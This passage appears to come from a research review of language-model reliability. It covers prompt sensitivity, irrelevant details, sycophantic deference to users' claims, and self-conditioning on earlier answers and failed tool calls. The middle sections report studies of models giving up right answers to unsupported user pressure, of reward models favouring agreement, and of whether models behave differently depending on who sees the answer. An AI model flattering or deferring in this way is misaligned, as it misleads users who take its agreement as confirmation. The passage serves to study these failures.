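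Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When they scored Gemma 2 9B by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead had another language model read the full replies and judge whether they matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The judging model's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

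The separator experiment may have the same problem. In Su and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% on ARC and Gemma 2 9B averaged 61%. Hua and colleagues' judge gave them 83% and 90%. The prompts also differed, but gaps this large suggest that Su and colleagues' scoring missed many right answers.

Better scoring does not entirely remove the effect, because individual answers can change while the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues' annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, a model's 12 answers were a mix of right and wrong. The models used greedy decoding, so random draws should not explain this. As in the re-asking example, gains on some questions mostly offset losses on others.

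Twelve templates give an answer many chances to change, so the effect of rewording a question once must be smaller than 27%. If one template out of 12 disagrees with the rest, 11 of the 66 possible pairs of templates disagree, or 17%. If the templates split six and six, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree, or 55%. Multiplying both percentages by 27% gives a range of about 5% to 15%, which is the share of questions where a single rewording would change whether these models' answers were right.

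It is unclear whether newer models are steadier. On ARC, the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025, varied about as little as those of the older Gemma 2. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that size and instruction tuning help, but they also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were less steady than ordinary ones. Many recent models have this design. None of these rewording experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know how steady those are.

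### Irrelevant details

An irrelevant detail adds information to a problem without changing its solution. If the birdseed problem included the detail that five of the birds were smaller than the rest, the man would still need 90 cups of seed. A model that answered 85 would have treated the detail as part of the calculation.

Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 that irrelevant context could distract language models. The best-known later test is GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues. *LPDS* (2026) explains that this test turns 100 school arithmetic problems into templates in which testers can change the names and numbers. A variant called GSM-NoOp adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower scores on such variants as a sign that models were matching patterns from their training data and not really reasoning.

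The evidence from changed names and numbers was weaker than it first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports that, in a new analysis of 20 models, changing them had a statistically significant effect on only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained part or all of the decline in several cases.

The effect of an irrelevant clause on accuracy depends on its content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares GSM-NoOp clauses with two kinds of filler. Filler with numbers lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they reasoned first. The GSM-NoOp clauses, which read like a natural part of the problem, lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect, so extra text alone was not enough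 to cause the errors.

More recent models show the same weakness on harder problems. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models, including Qwen3.7 Max, on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that was typically 37 words long. Each model answered every version five times at temperature zero. The passage lowered average accuracy from 58.7% to 46.4%. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy was virtually unchanged.

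Models that reasoned by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. But models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while the answers of those that reasoned by default varied more from run to run.

The passages seem to have affected more than the answers the models were already unsure of. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the share with correct reasoning fell by 12 points, almost as much as accuracy did. The final answer still followed from the written reasoning about as often as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But Akimitsu did not include a neutral passage of the same length, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of misleading content from that of extra text.

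*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of several kinds of irrelevant text across 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with an unrelated document, by 20% with an unrelated chat, and by 38% with text that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. These averages give extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average, the 38% drop would be 29%.

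The look-alike text lowered the score on a mathematics competition only slightly, from 87.7 to 83.2. On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the score fell from 87.3 to 37.4. A look-alike document there may well suggest a plausible wrong answer, and a model that accepts that answer is responding to bad information more than to an irrelevant detail.

Models cope better with irrelevant details that are easy to recognise. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests open models on four-step logic problems with unnecessary rules added. Most models were stable with 32 extra rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B, still solved every problem with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 extra rules, while some models without special training in reasoning had no trouble with 128. An unused rule in a logic puzzle doesn't lead to an answer, whereas a stray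 number in an arithmetic problem can easily be included in the calculation. This difference also matters for placebo feedback, because a placebo that removes a tempting number or name along with the diagnosis may make the real feedback look more or less useful than it is.

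## When a user disagrees or supplies a new claim

A user's objection or rival answer can be evidence, unlike a stray number in an arithmetic problem. A user who writes "I think it's Sydney" may have information that the model lacks. Whether the model should change its answer depends on how strong that evidence is, which can be calculated using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

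### How much a claim is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model favours A at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone then claims that the answer is B. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(claim if A is true) / P(claim if B is true).

If a user is 3 times as likely to make a claim when B is true as when B is false, the claim lowers the odds against B from 4:1 to 4:3. If the claim comes from a better source and is 18 times as likely when B is true, the odds fall to 4:18.

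| | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any claim | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% | A |
| After the user's claim (factor of 3) | 4 to 3 | 57% | 43% | A |
| After the better source's claim (factor of 18) | 4 to 18 | 18% | 82% | B |

On a question with two answers, a factor of 3 describes a person who is right 75% of the time, and a factor of 18 describes a source that is right about 95% of the time. In log-odds, the model starts with a margin of 1.39 for A. The user's claim lowers that margin by 1.10, which leaves A ahead, so the model should keep its answer. The better source's claim lowers it by 2.89, which is more than the starting margin, so the model should change its answer.

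A model can update by exactly the right amount on a user's claim and still give the worse answer, B. If it samples its reply, its chance of answering B rises from 20% before the claim to 43% after it.

Even "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong. If users question 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the question is three times as likely after a wrong answer. It carries no information when a tester sends it after every answer, but the model can't distinguish a tester from an ordinary user. It is therefore reasonable for the model to become somewhat less confident after a bare objection, although the objection doesn't indicate the right answer.

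Sycophancy means giving a user's stated view more weight than the support offered for it warrants. By this definition, a model that switched to B just because the first user said it was right would be sycophantic even if B later turned out to be right, because the information available to the model at the time did not show that it was.

Researchers have used Bayes' rule to judge how models update their answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave much more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that agreed with it. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong advice has equal weight in both cases, so if agreement multiplies the odds of the answer by 3, contradiction divides them by 3. *BASIL* (2025) reports that sycophancy increased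 error mostly in models that already changed their estimates too much.

### Changing who makes the claim

If models defer to users to please them, the same claim should have less effect when it comes from someone else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that Llama 3.3 70B had scored as most plausible.

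The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user ("I believe the answer is…"), to a friend or stranger, to an expert, to a textbook or other reference work, or to several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. Models adopted the wrong answer from every kind of source, but far more often from sources that seemed credible than from the user. They still followed the user more often than the friend or stranger, who offered no more support, which is weak evidence that the user has some special influence.

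Models also followed an independent source more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, which is broadly consistent with Bayes' rule. A source that is right only 20% of the time should push a model towards the other answer when there are two options, but its claim deserves a little weight when there are ten, because it is still twice as accurate as a random guess.

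All the claims in these tests were false, but adopting one was sometimes reasonable. Relying on a source that is right 90% of the time may be a good policy for a model, even though the source will sometimes mislead it.

When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, the models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. For most models, a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned was nearly as persuasive as the tool's own output. The models seem to have responded more to the apparent evidence than to who delivered it.

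The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended solely on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. The models did use the information about who would see the answer in a separate task, where the best choice depended on whether the user would see the reply, so they had not simply ignored it.

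This is good evidence against the idea that these models flatter users only when the user will read the answer. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement, because training could make a model tend to agree no matter who reads the answer.

### Movement without evidence

Some of the effect may not come from weighing evidence. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights. They measured how far different sentences reduced the right answer's lead over the option each sentence named. One sentence was a placebo, "One of the listed options is B", which should have no effect because it is true whether or not B is the right answer. It had between half and all of the effect of a statement by a professor, so just having "B" in the context made "B" more probable.

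Shapira and colleagues did not include a placebo like this, so their experiment can't show how much of the change in the GPT and Claude models' answers had the same cause. Their comparisons between sources are less affected, because every version named the option.

The size of the shift is also hard to justify. In a later experiment, Shapira and colleagues measured the effect of "I believe the answer is…" on Llama 3.1 8B. When the suggestion was wrong, it raised the log-odds of the suggested option by an average of 5.59, or a factor of about 270. On a four-option question, a shift that large would be appropriate for a source that is right about 99% of the time. Sources that the prompt described as reliable raised the log-odds by 6.49. A post-trained model's probabilities are often too extreme, so the factor should not be taken literally, but it is still a problem that a bare opinion moved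 the model almost as much as a source described as reliable.

### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

A model that resists users may also resist correct suggestions, whoever makes them. To test this, Shapira and colleagues made half of their questions ones that a model had first answered incorrectly, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
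|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

The percentages combine right and wrong suggestions, so 78% is not the rate at which Sonnet 5 gave up correct answers. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But neither model was very selective about suggestions from experts, reference works and tools, half of which were right. Opus 5 rejected nearly three-quarters of them, while Sonnet 5 accepted almost all, including the wrong ones.

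Opus 5 might have started with larger leads, which would make any claim less likely to change its answer. The researchers therefore compared each model with itself, before and after simple measures against sycophancy, such as a system prompt that warned about it. Measures that made a model follow users less often also made it follow credible sources less often. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the GPT and Claude models and 0.90 for two open models.

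### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were set to zero. The estimate was

−w × (rate of change of the loss as w changes),

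where the loss is the negative log-probability of the reply. Like Liu and Chu's formula for prompt sensitivity, this is a straight-line approximation. The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Each model has billions of weights, so this was about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

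Removing the same weights made the models less responsive to credible sources, even when those sources were right. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved such sources.

| Model and the source's claim | Shift towards the claim before removal (log-odds) | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct claim | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama, wrong claim | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen, correct claim | 24.86 | 18.72 |
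| Qwen, wrong claim | 24.97 | 15.91 |

For Llama, the treatment reduced the effect of correct claims by 53% and that of wrong claims by 40%, so it weakened useful updating more than harmful updating. The pattern was reversed for Qwen, with reductions of 25% for correct claims and 36% for wrong ones.

The researchers also chose 1,000 weights using only examples of deference to reliable sources. About a third of these were in the original set. When they repeated the original selection with different examples, 70% to 85% of the weights matched, so the weights for the two behaviours overlap substantially but far from completely.

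From these results, Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is in-context updating that gives the user's claim too much influence. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes only from the two small models, because the researchers had no access to the weights of GPT-5.6 or Claude. The conclusion also applies only to factual questions. Removing the relevant weights from the small models did not consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or validation of their conduct, which other researchers also call sycophancy.

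### Training on human approval

The better-known explanation is that training on human preferences teaches models to agree, because raters may prefer replies that support what the user already thinks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (Shapira is the first author of both papers.) In their idealised version of preference training, a reward model gives each reply a score r, and training multiplies the reply's probability by e^(βr), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. It follows that

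odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting replies).

If that ratio is 3, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training will agree 43% of the time afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as for the user's claim in the Bayes example, so a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether the model gave the claim some weight as evidence or had learned to agree.

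The researchers tested which replies real reward models favour, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or questioned the model's reply. For each prompt, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several replies to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy, but these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

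Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After instruction tuning, an earlier stage, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training.

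This does not entirely rule out human approval as a cause. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. Their three models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

Yao and colleagues found two behaviours that appear at different stages of training, which helps explain why studies disagree about the cause. Even base models deferred to a claim placed before the question, and they ranked sources in much the same order as their post-trained versions. When a user instead replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

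Even this second behaviour was present before preference training. In the Tülu 3 series, the instruction-tuned model gave in most often and preference training reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandoned right answers in conversation, but the study's rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, so the models were responding to more than a bare objection.

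The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining seems to teach models to use claims in the context, and later training changes how strongly those claims affect their answers, particularly when someone contradicts them. Rewarding agreement is one way to make that effect too strong. The evidence does not support the view that sycophancy is only approval-seeking that preference training adds at the end.

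### Objecting and supplying an answer

Most pushback combines an objection with a suggested answer. In 2023, Laban and colleagues tested the objection alone and found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often failed to defend correct answers against invalid arguments. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) recounts both findings.

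Tran separated the two parts. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 short trivia questions under greedy decoding, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different second messages:

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement and a request to answer again | 2 | 8 |
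| Objection only | 12 | 71 |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 |
| Objection and right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 |
| Objection and wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Re-asking the question and agreeing with the model's answer corrected almost no wrong answers. The re-asking message told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which may have discouraged corrections. But a shorter message without that instruction, "Again, briefly", corrected only four answers.

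An objection without an answer corrected 15% of the wrong answers and lost 60% of the right ones, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Supplying an answer was much more effective, whether or not it was correct. When the user stated an answer without objecting, the model moved to the right one in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and lost its own right answer to a wrong one in 65% of the cases where it had been right. (At least 80% of the losses after an objection with the right answer were scoring errors.)

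Oddly, the model resisted wrong answers better when the user also objected, losing 30 right answers compared with 77 without the objection. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but any of the several templates Tran used for the objections may have made the model more cautious.

Tran repeated the main comparison on other small open models: the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. (Tran withdrew the results for Qwen3 8B because its replies were cut off.) In every complete set of results, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as re-asking or agreeing. Phi-4 was much more selective than the main model. On the trivia questions, it corrected 50 of about 60 wrong answers when the user objected and supplied the right one, but lost only 8 of about 140 right answers when the user supplied a wrong one.

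Of the 81 mistakes in the main experiment, repeating the question through the fifth turn fixed only two. Starting a new chat fixed none, as expected under greedy decoding. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these mistakes, but also on 62% of its right answers.

An answer can also come from a retrieved document instead of a user. When any of four models kept a wrong answer after being asked again, Tran gave it the highest-ranked sentence containing the right answer from documents about the question. This fixed 67% to 76% of the errors. The highest-ranked sentence without the answer fixed only 2% to 12%. On questions the models had answered correctly, sentences without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. These were short factual questions without reasoning, so a model that worked through a problem might do better with only a hint.

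Yao and colleagues found a similar effect when they moved the same sentence. Post-trained models adopted a wrong answer in 12% to 52% of cases when "I think the answer is…" came before the question, and in 61% to 100% when it came in reply to the model's own answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of the right answers it had held most firmly. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a firmly held answer should need stronger evidence to overturn it. A fixed shift toward the user's answer would produce the same result if it were large enough to overturn even the firmest answers, but an unsupported opinion doesn't deserve that much weight. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, keeping about three-quarters of its firmest answers.

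### When resistance impairs updating

Making a model hold on to its answers can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Unsupported yielding is the share of right answers that a model gives up under pressure. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after seeing relevant evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage or a worked solution.

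Before any extra training, four small open models behaved as follows, averaged over four sets of questions:

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating | Rational updating when the user gives the evidence as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

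Each pressure message, such as "I think the answer is Sydney. Are you sure?", named a wrong answer. Judging by Tran's results, these messages probably changed the models' answers differently than an objection alone would have. The last column suggests that the models gave evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's own view, which is hard to explain if the changes were mainly due to sycophancy.

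Ma and colleagues then used preference training to teach the models to keep right answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 points but also its rational updating by 53.7 points. In Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the training reduced yielding on all four sets of questions but impaired some form of updating on three. Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training, yielded more often after it.

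Training for both goals together worked better, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The conflict is not inevitable, though, since joint training reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 46.9 points and increased its updating by 13.5 points on questions about obscure people and works.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the models contributed to both behaviours. On one set of questions, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential neurons. Some overlap is expected, since they measured both by looking for components that shift probability between a right and a wrong answer. Still, the overlap and the experiment on removing weights together make the conflict in training less surprising.

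The tests may encourage the wrong solution. Every pressure message supported a wrong answer, so a model could get a perfect score for resistance by ignoring all second messages. Accepting all of them would instead give it a perfect score for updating.

### What agreement after pushback is worth

When a model switches to the user's answer, the user may take this as confirmation. The switch is weaker evidence the more often the model would also have accepted a wrong answer.

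In Tran's main experiment, when the user stated a different answer without objecting, Qwen2.5 7B switched to it 70% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. The model was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to agree with a right user as with a wrong one. If users who disagree with it are right half the time, its agreement raises the chance that a particular user is right from 50% to 52%. With objections included, that chance would rise to 76% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 94% for Phi-4. These estimates leave out cases where the user and the model are both wrong, but they show how much the value of agreement as evidence can vary between models.

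A switch to the right answer is also poor evidence of self-correction when the user has just supplied that answer, because the model may have copied it without finding anything wrong with the old one. On two other sets of questions, 70% to 91% of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the user's words exactly. A correction is better evidence when the user objects without giving an answer, because the model has to find the new answer itself. But in Tran's main experiment, almost six right answers became wrong after such objections for each wrong answer that became right.

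Keeping the original answer is ambiguous too. The model may have given the claim its proper weight, or the original answer's lead over the alternatives may have been so large that no claim would have changed it. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increased these leads by a factor of about 2 to 20, usually with only small gains in accuracy. A larger lead makes an answer harder to change, whether it is right or wrong.

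A user can check this by asking the original question in two new conversations and suggesting a different answer in each. If the model accepts both, its agreement isn't evidence that either one is right.

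## How a model's earlier answer affects its next one

Starting a new conversation removes both the user's earlier claims and the model's earlier answer from the context. That earlier answer can affect the next one as much as anything the user writes. A user's message may contain new information about the world. The model's intermediate steps can also help, as in the birdseed problem, but its guesses add no information it did not already have. The distinction between the model's text and other people's hardly matters in pretraining, because someone else wrote the text.

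### Observing a choice and making one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it, and a model learns to predict records of the expert's choices and their results. If a record shows that the expert opened box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there.

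Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 50%, and the software draws box 1. If the model treats this draw like one of the expert's choices, it will predict with certainty that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if the software had drawn that instead. The right prediction is still 50%, because the draw was random and didn't depend on where the prize is.

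Researchers who study causation distinguish between observing an action a and intervening, written do(a), which means setting the action independently of the hidden facts. If θ is the hidden fact and o is the outcome, the two cases give

after observing: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

after intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would choose a. A model can learn from the results of its own actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

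This mistake can even make a model more confident after a failure. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the model should become less confident that machine 3 is the best. But if the model treats its own play as the expert's, the play multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6, which outweighs the loss.

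| Probability that machine 3 is the best | Own play treated as the expert's | Own play treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After one loss | 33% | 8% |
| After one win | 82% | 43% |

Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations with each method. In one run with the mistake, the player chose machine 3 in 19 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. In another, the player settled mostly on a different bad machine, and in the third, the player found the best one. In all three runs without the mistake, the player ended on the best machine.

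### Experts and the model's own guesses

In ordinary text, the hidden fact can be anything the writer knew and the model does not. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu, but a model can generate the same sentence without any information about the menu. It is then a mistake for the model to treat its own sentence as evidence of what the menu contains. Ortega and colleagues note that this mistake matters little when the rest of the context settles the question, for example because the user has pasted in the menu.

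Instruction tuning may make the problem worse. It trains a model on good answers, which read as if written by someone who knows the subject, and a sentence from a reliable writer is strong evidence about the world. If the slot machine expert had been right 90% of the time, the mistaken factor would be 36 instead of 6, and a single loss would raise the probability of machine 3 from 20% to 75%. Experts also seldom publish an answer and immediately retract it, so a retraction is an unlikely continuation of expert text. This is an argument and not an experimental result, and overconfidence may also have other causes. For example, annotators who want to teach a model to say "I don't know" have to find out what the model knows as well as what is true.

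Training can change how a model's earlier answer affects its next one if the training contexts include the model's own output. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model samples an action, and an expert then shows what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action but leaves the model's action in the context for the next step. The model can therefore learn how little information its own guesses provide. The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings of experts are not enough.

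Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers puts a model's own mistakes into its context during training. It doesn't show the model what an expert would do next, but it rewards attempts that recover from those mistakes. This training should make the model less likely to rely on its earlier guesses, at least on similar problems.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a model's tool call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and the error message to the transcript and lets the model continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes the model less likely to write the same call again. The measure was

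corrective gain = log p(failed call | context before the attempt) − log p(failed call | context with the call and its error message).

A positive gain means that the record made the failed call less likely. The average gain was negative for all six models.

These models were very small, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest of them. In the main test, they worked in a simulated office with 12 tools for tasks such as writing files and finding contacts. Gumaan created the failed calls by putting a mistake into a correct call, such as a wrong tool name or a missing argument. Every model therefore faced the same mistakes, but had not made them itself.

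The average gain was −17.4 nats. Adding 1 nat, the unit of the natural logarithm, to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7. The failed call gained 1.03 nats per token, a factor of about 2.8. Over a call of about 17 tokens, that multiplies the probability by more than 30 million. The number is so large partly because any exact string of 17 tokens usually has a tiny probability to begin with.

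Gumaan also compared four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call beforehand, but reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards. The failed call's share after the attempt varied widely between models, reaching 0.88 in the smallest but only 0.25 in Llama 3.2 1B, which never repeated the call under greedy decoding.

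The correct call also became more likely, since it shared most of its tokens with the failed one. But it gained only 4.3 nats, so the failed call still ended up more likely.

### Copying and meaning

When a call fails, its record adds both the call's exact words and an error message to the context. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded."

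copying term = log p(failed call | call and neutral message) − log p(failed call | context before the attempt)

meaning term = log p(failed call | call and error message) − log p(failed call | call and neutral message)

The two terms sum to the negative of the corrective gain. On average, copying contributed 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message should have made the meaning term negative, but that term added 2.8 nats, possibly because the message named the tool and the faulty argument again.

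Gumaan also tested three of the models on repairing programs, using real Python error messages. The messages did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the copying effect was typically about 61 times as strong. The total effect was again about 1 nat per token.

The neutral message may not be entirely neutral. "Call recorded" could suggest that the call worked, which is also a reason not to repeat it. If so, the meaning term understates how much the error messages discouraged repetition. The overall increase does not depend on the neutral message.

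Other variations support the copying explanation. Shortening the error message or adding a detailed hint made little difference, but quoting the call again inside the message raised the call's log-probability by another 0.7 nats. If the same call had failed twice, the increase was 3.3 nats larger. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no detectable effect.

Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase and almost eliminated exact repeats under greedy decoding. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the improvement came from leaving out the call's wording, not from describing the error.

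Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, attempt 24 tasks on its own under greedy decoding:

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
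| Keep both but block exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| Use a description and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition because it restored the context that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding then produced the same mistake again. Sampling could have produced a different call.

Reducing repetition did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run with exact repeats blocked, it kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Another 18% of its actions were not calls, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting. The model solved the most tasks when instructed not to repeat calls, but the difference was only four tasks, and Gumaan could not identify the reason.

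### Do larger models do this?

Within each model family, Gumaan found a weaker effect in the larger models, mainly because they copied less. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion weights. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against using it as a prediction.

Larger models do repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3 Flash planned one step at a time, it made at least one identical repeat in 30% to 45% of cases on two sets of questions, often after a call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. These figures do not establish that recording the failure made a repeat more likely, because that would require knowing the call's probability before the attempt. The model may have arrived at the same call again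 from the same question.

Long series of simple steps provide better evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which errors in the history lead to more errors. Models had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on size among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. This fits the idea that training on a model's own attempts helps, although reasoning also lets the model recalculate each step.

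Limiting the history to the most recent turns also helped Gemma 3 12B keep going for longer. This worked because each step needed only the latest total. It would fail on a task where the model needed something from an earlier turn.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Copying does not explain every case in which a model keeps its answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. They either left the first answer visible in the transcript or replaced it with "xx". The second request included either advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy or no advice.

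Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When advice favoured the other option, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

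This resembles the mistake with the boxes, because the first answer was sampled randomly at temperature 1 and gave the model no new information about the city.

Seeing the earlier answer sometimes helped, however. Gemma gave contrary advice too much weight, so its confidence ended up 30 points too low when its answer was hidden. Seeing the answer offset this effect, and its confidence was then only 9 points too high.

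To test whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own right answer only 8.8% of the time. It was therefore still using the question, at least when the question was very easy.

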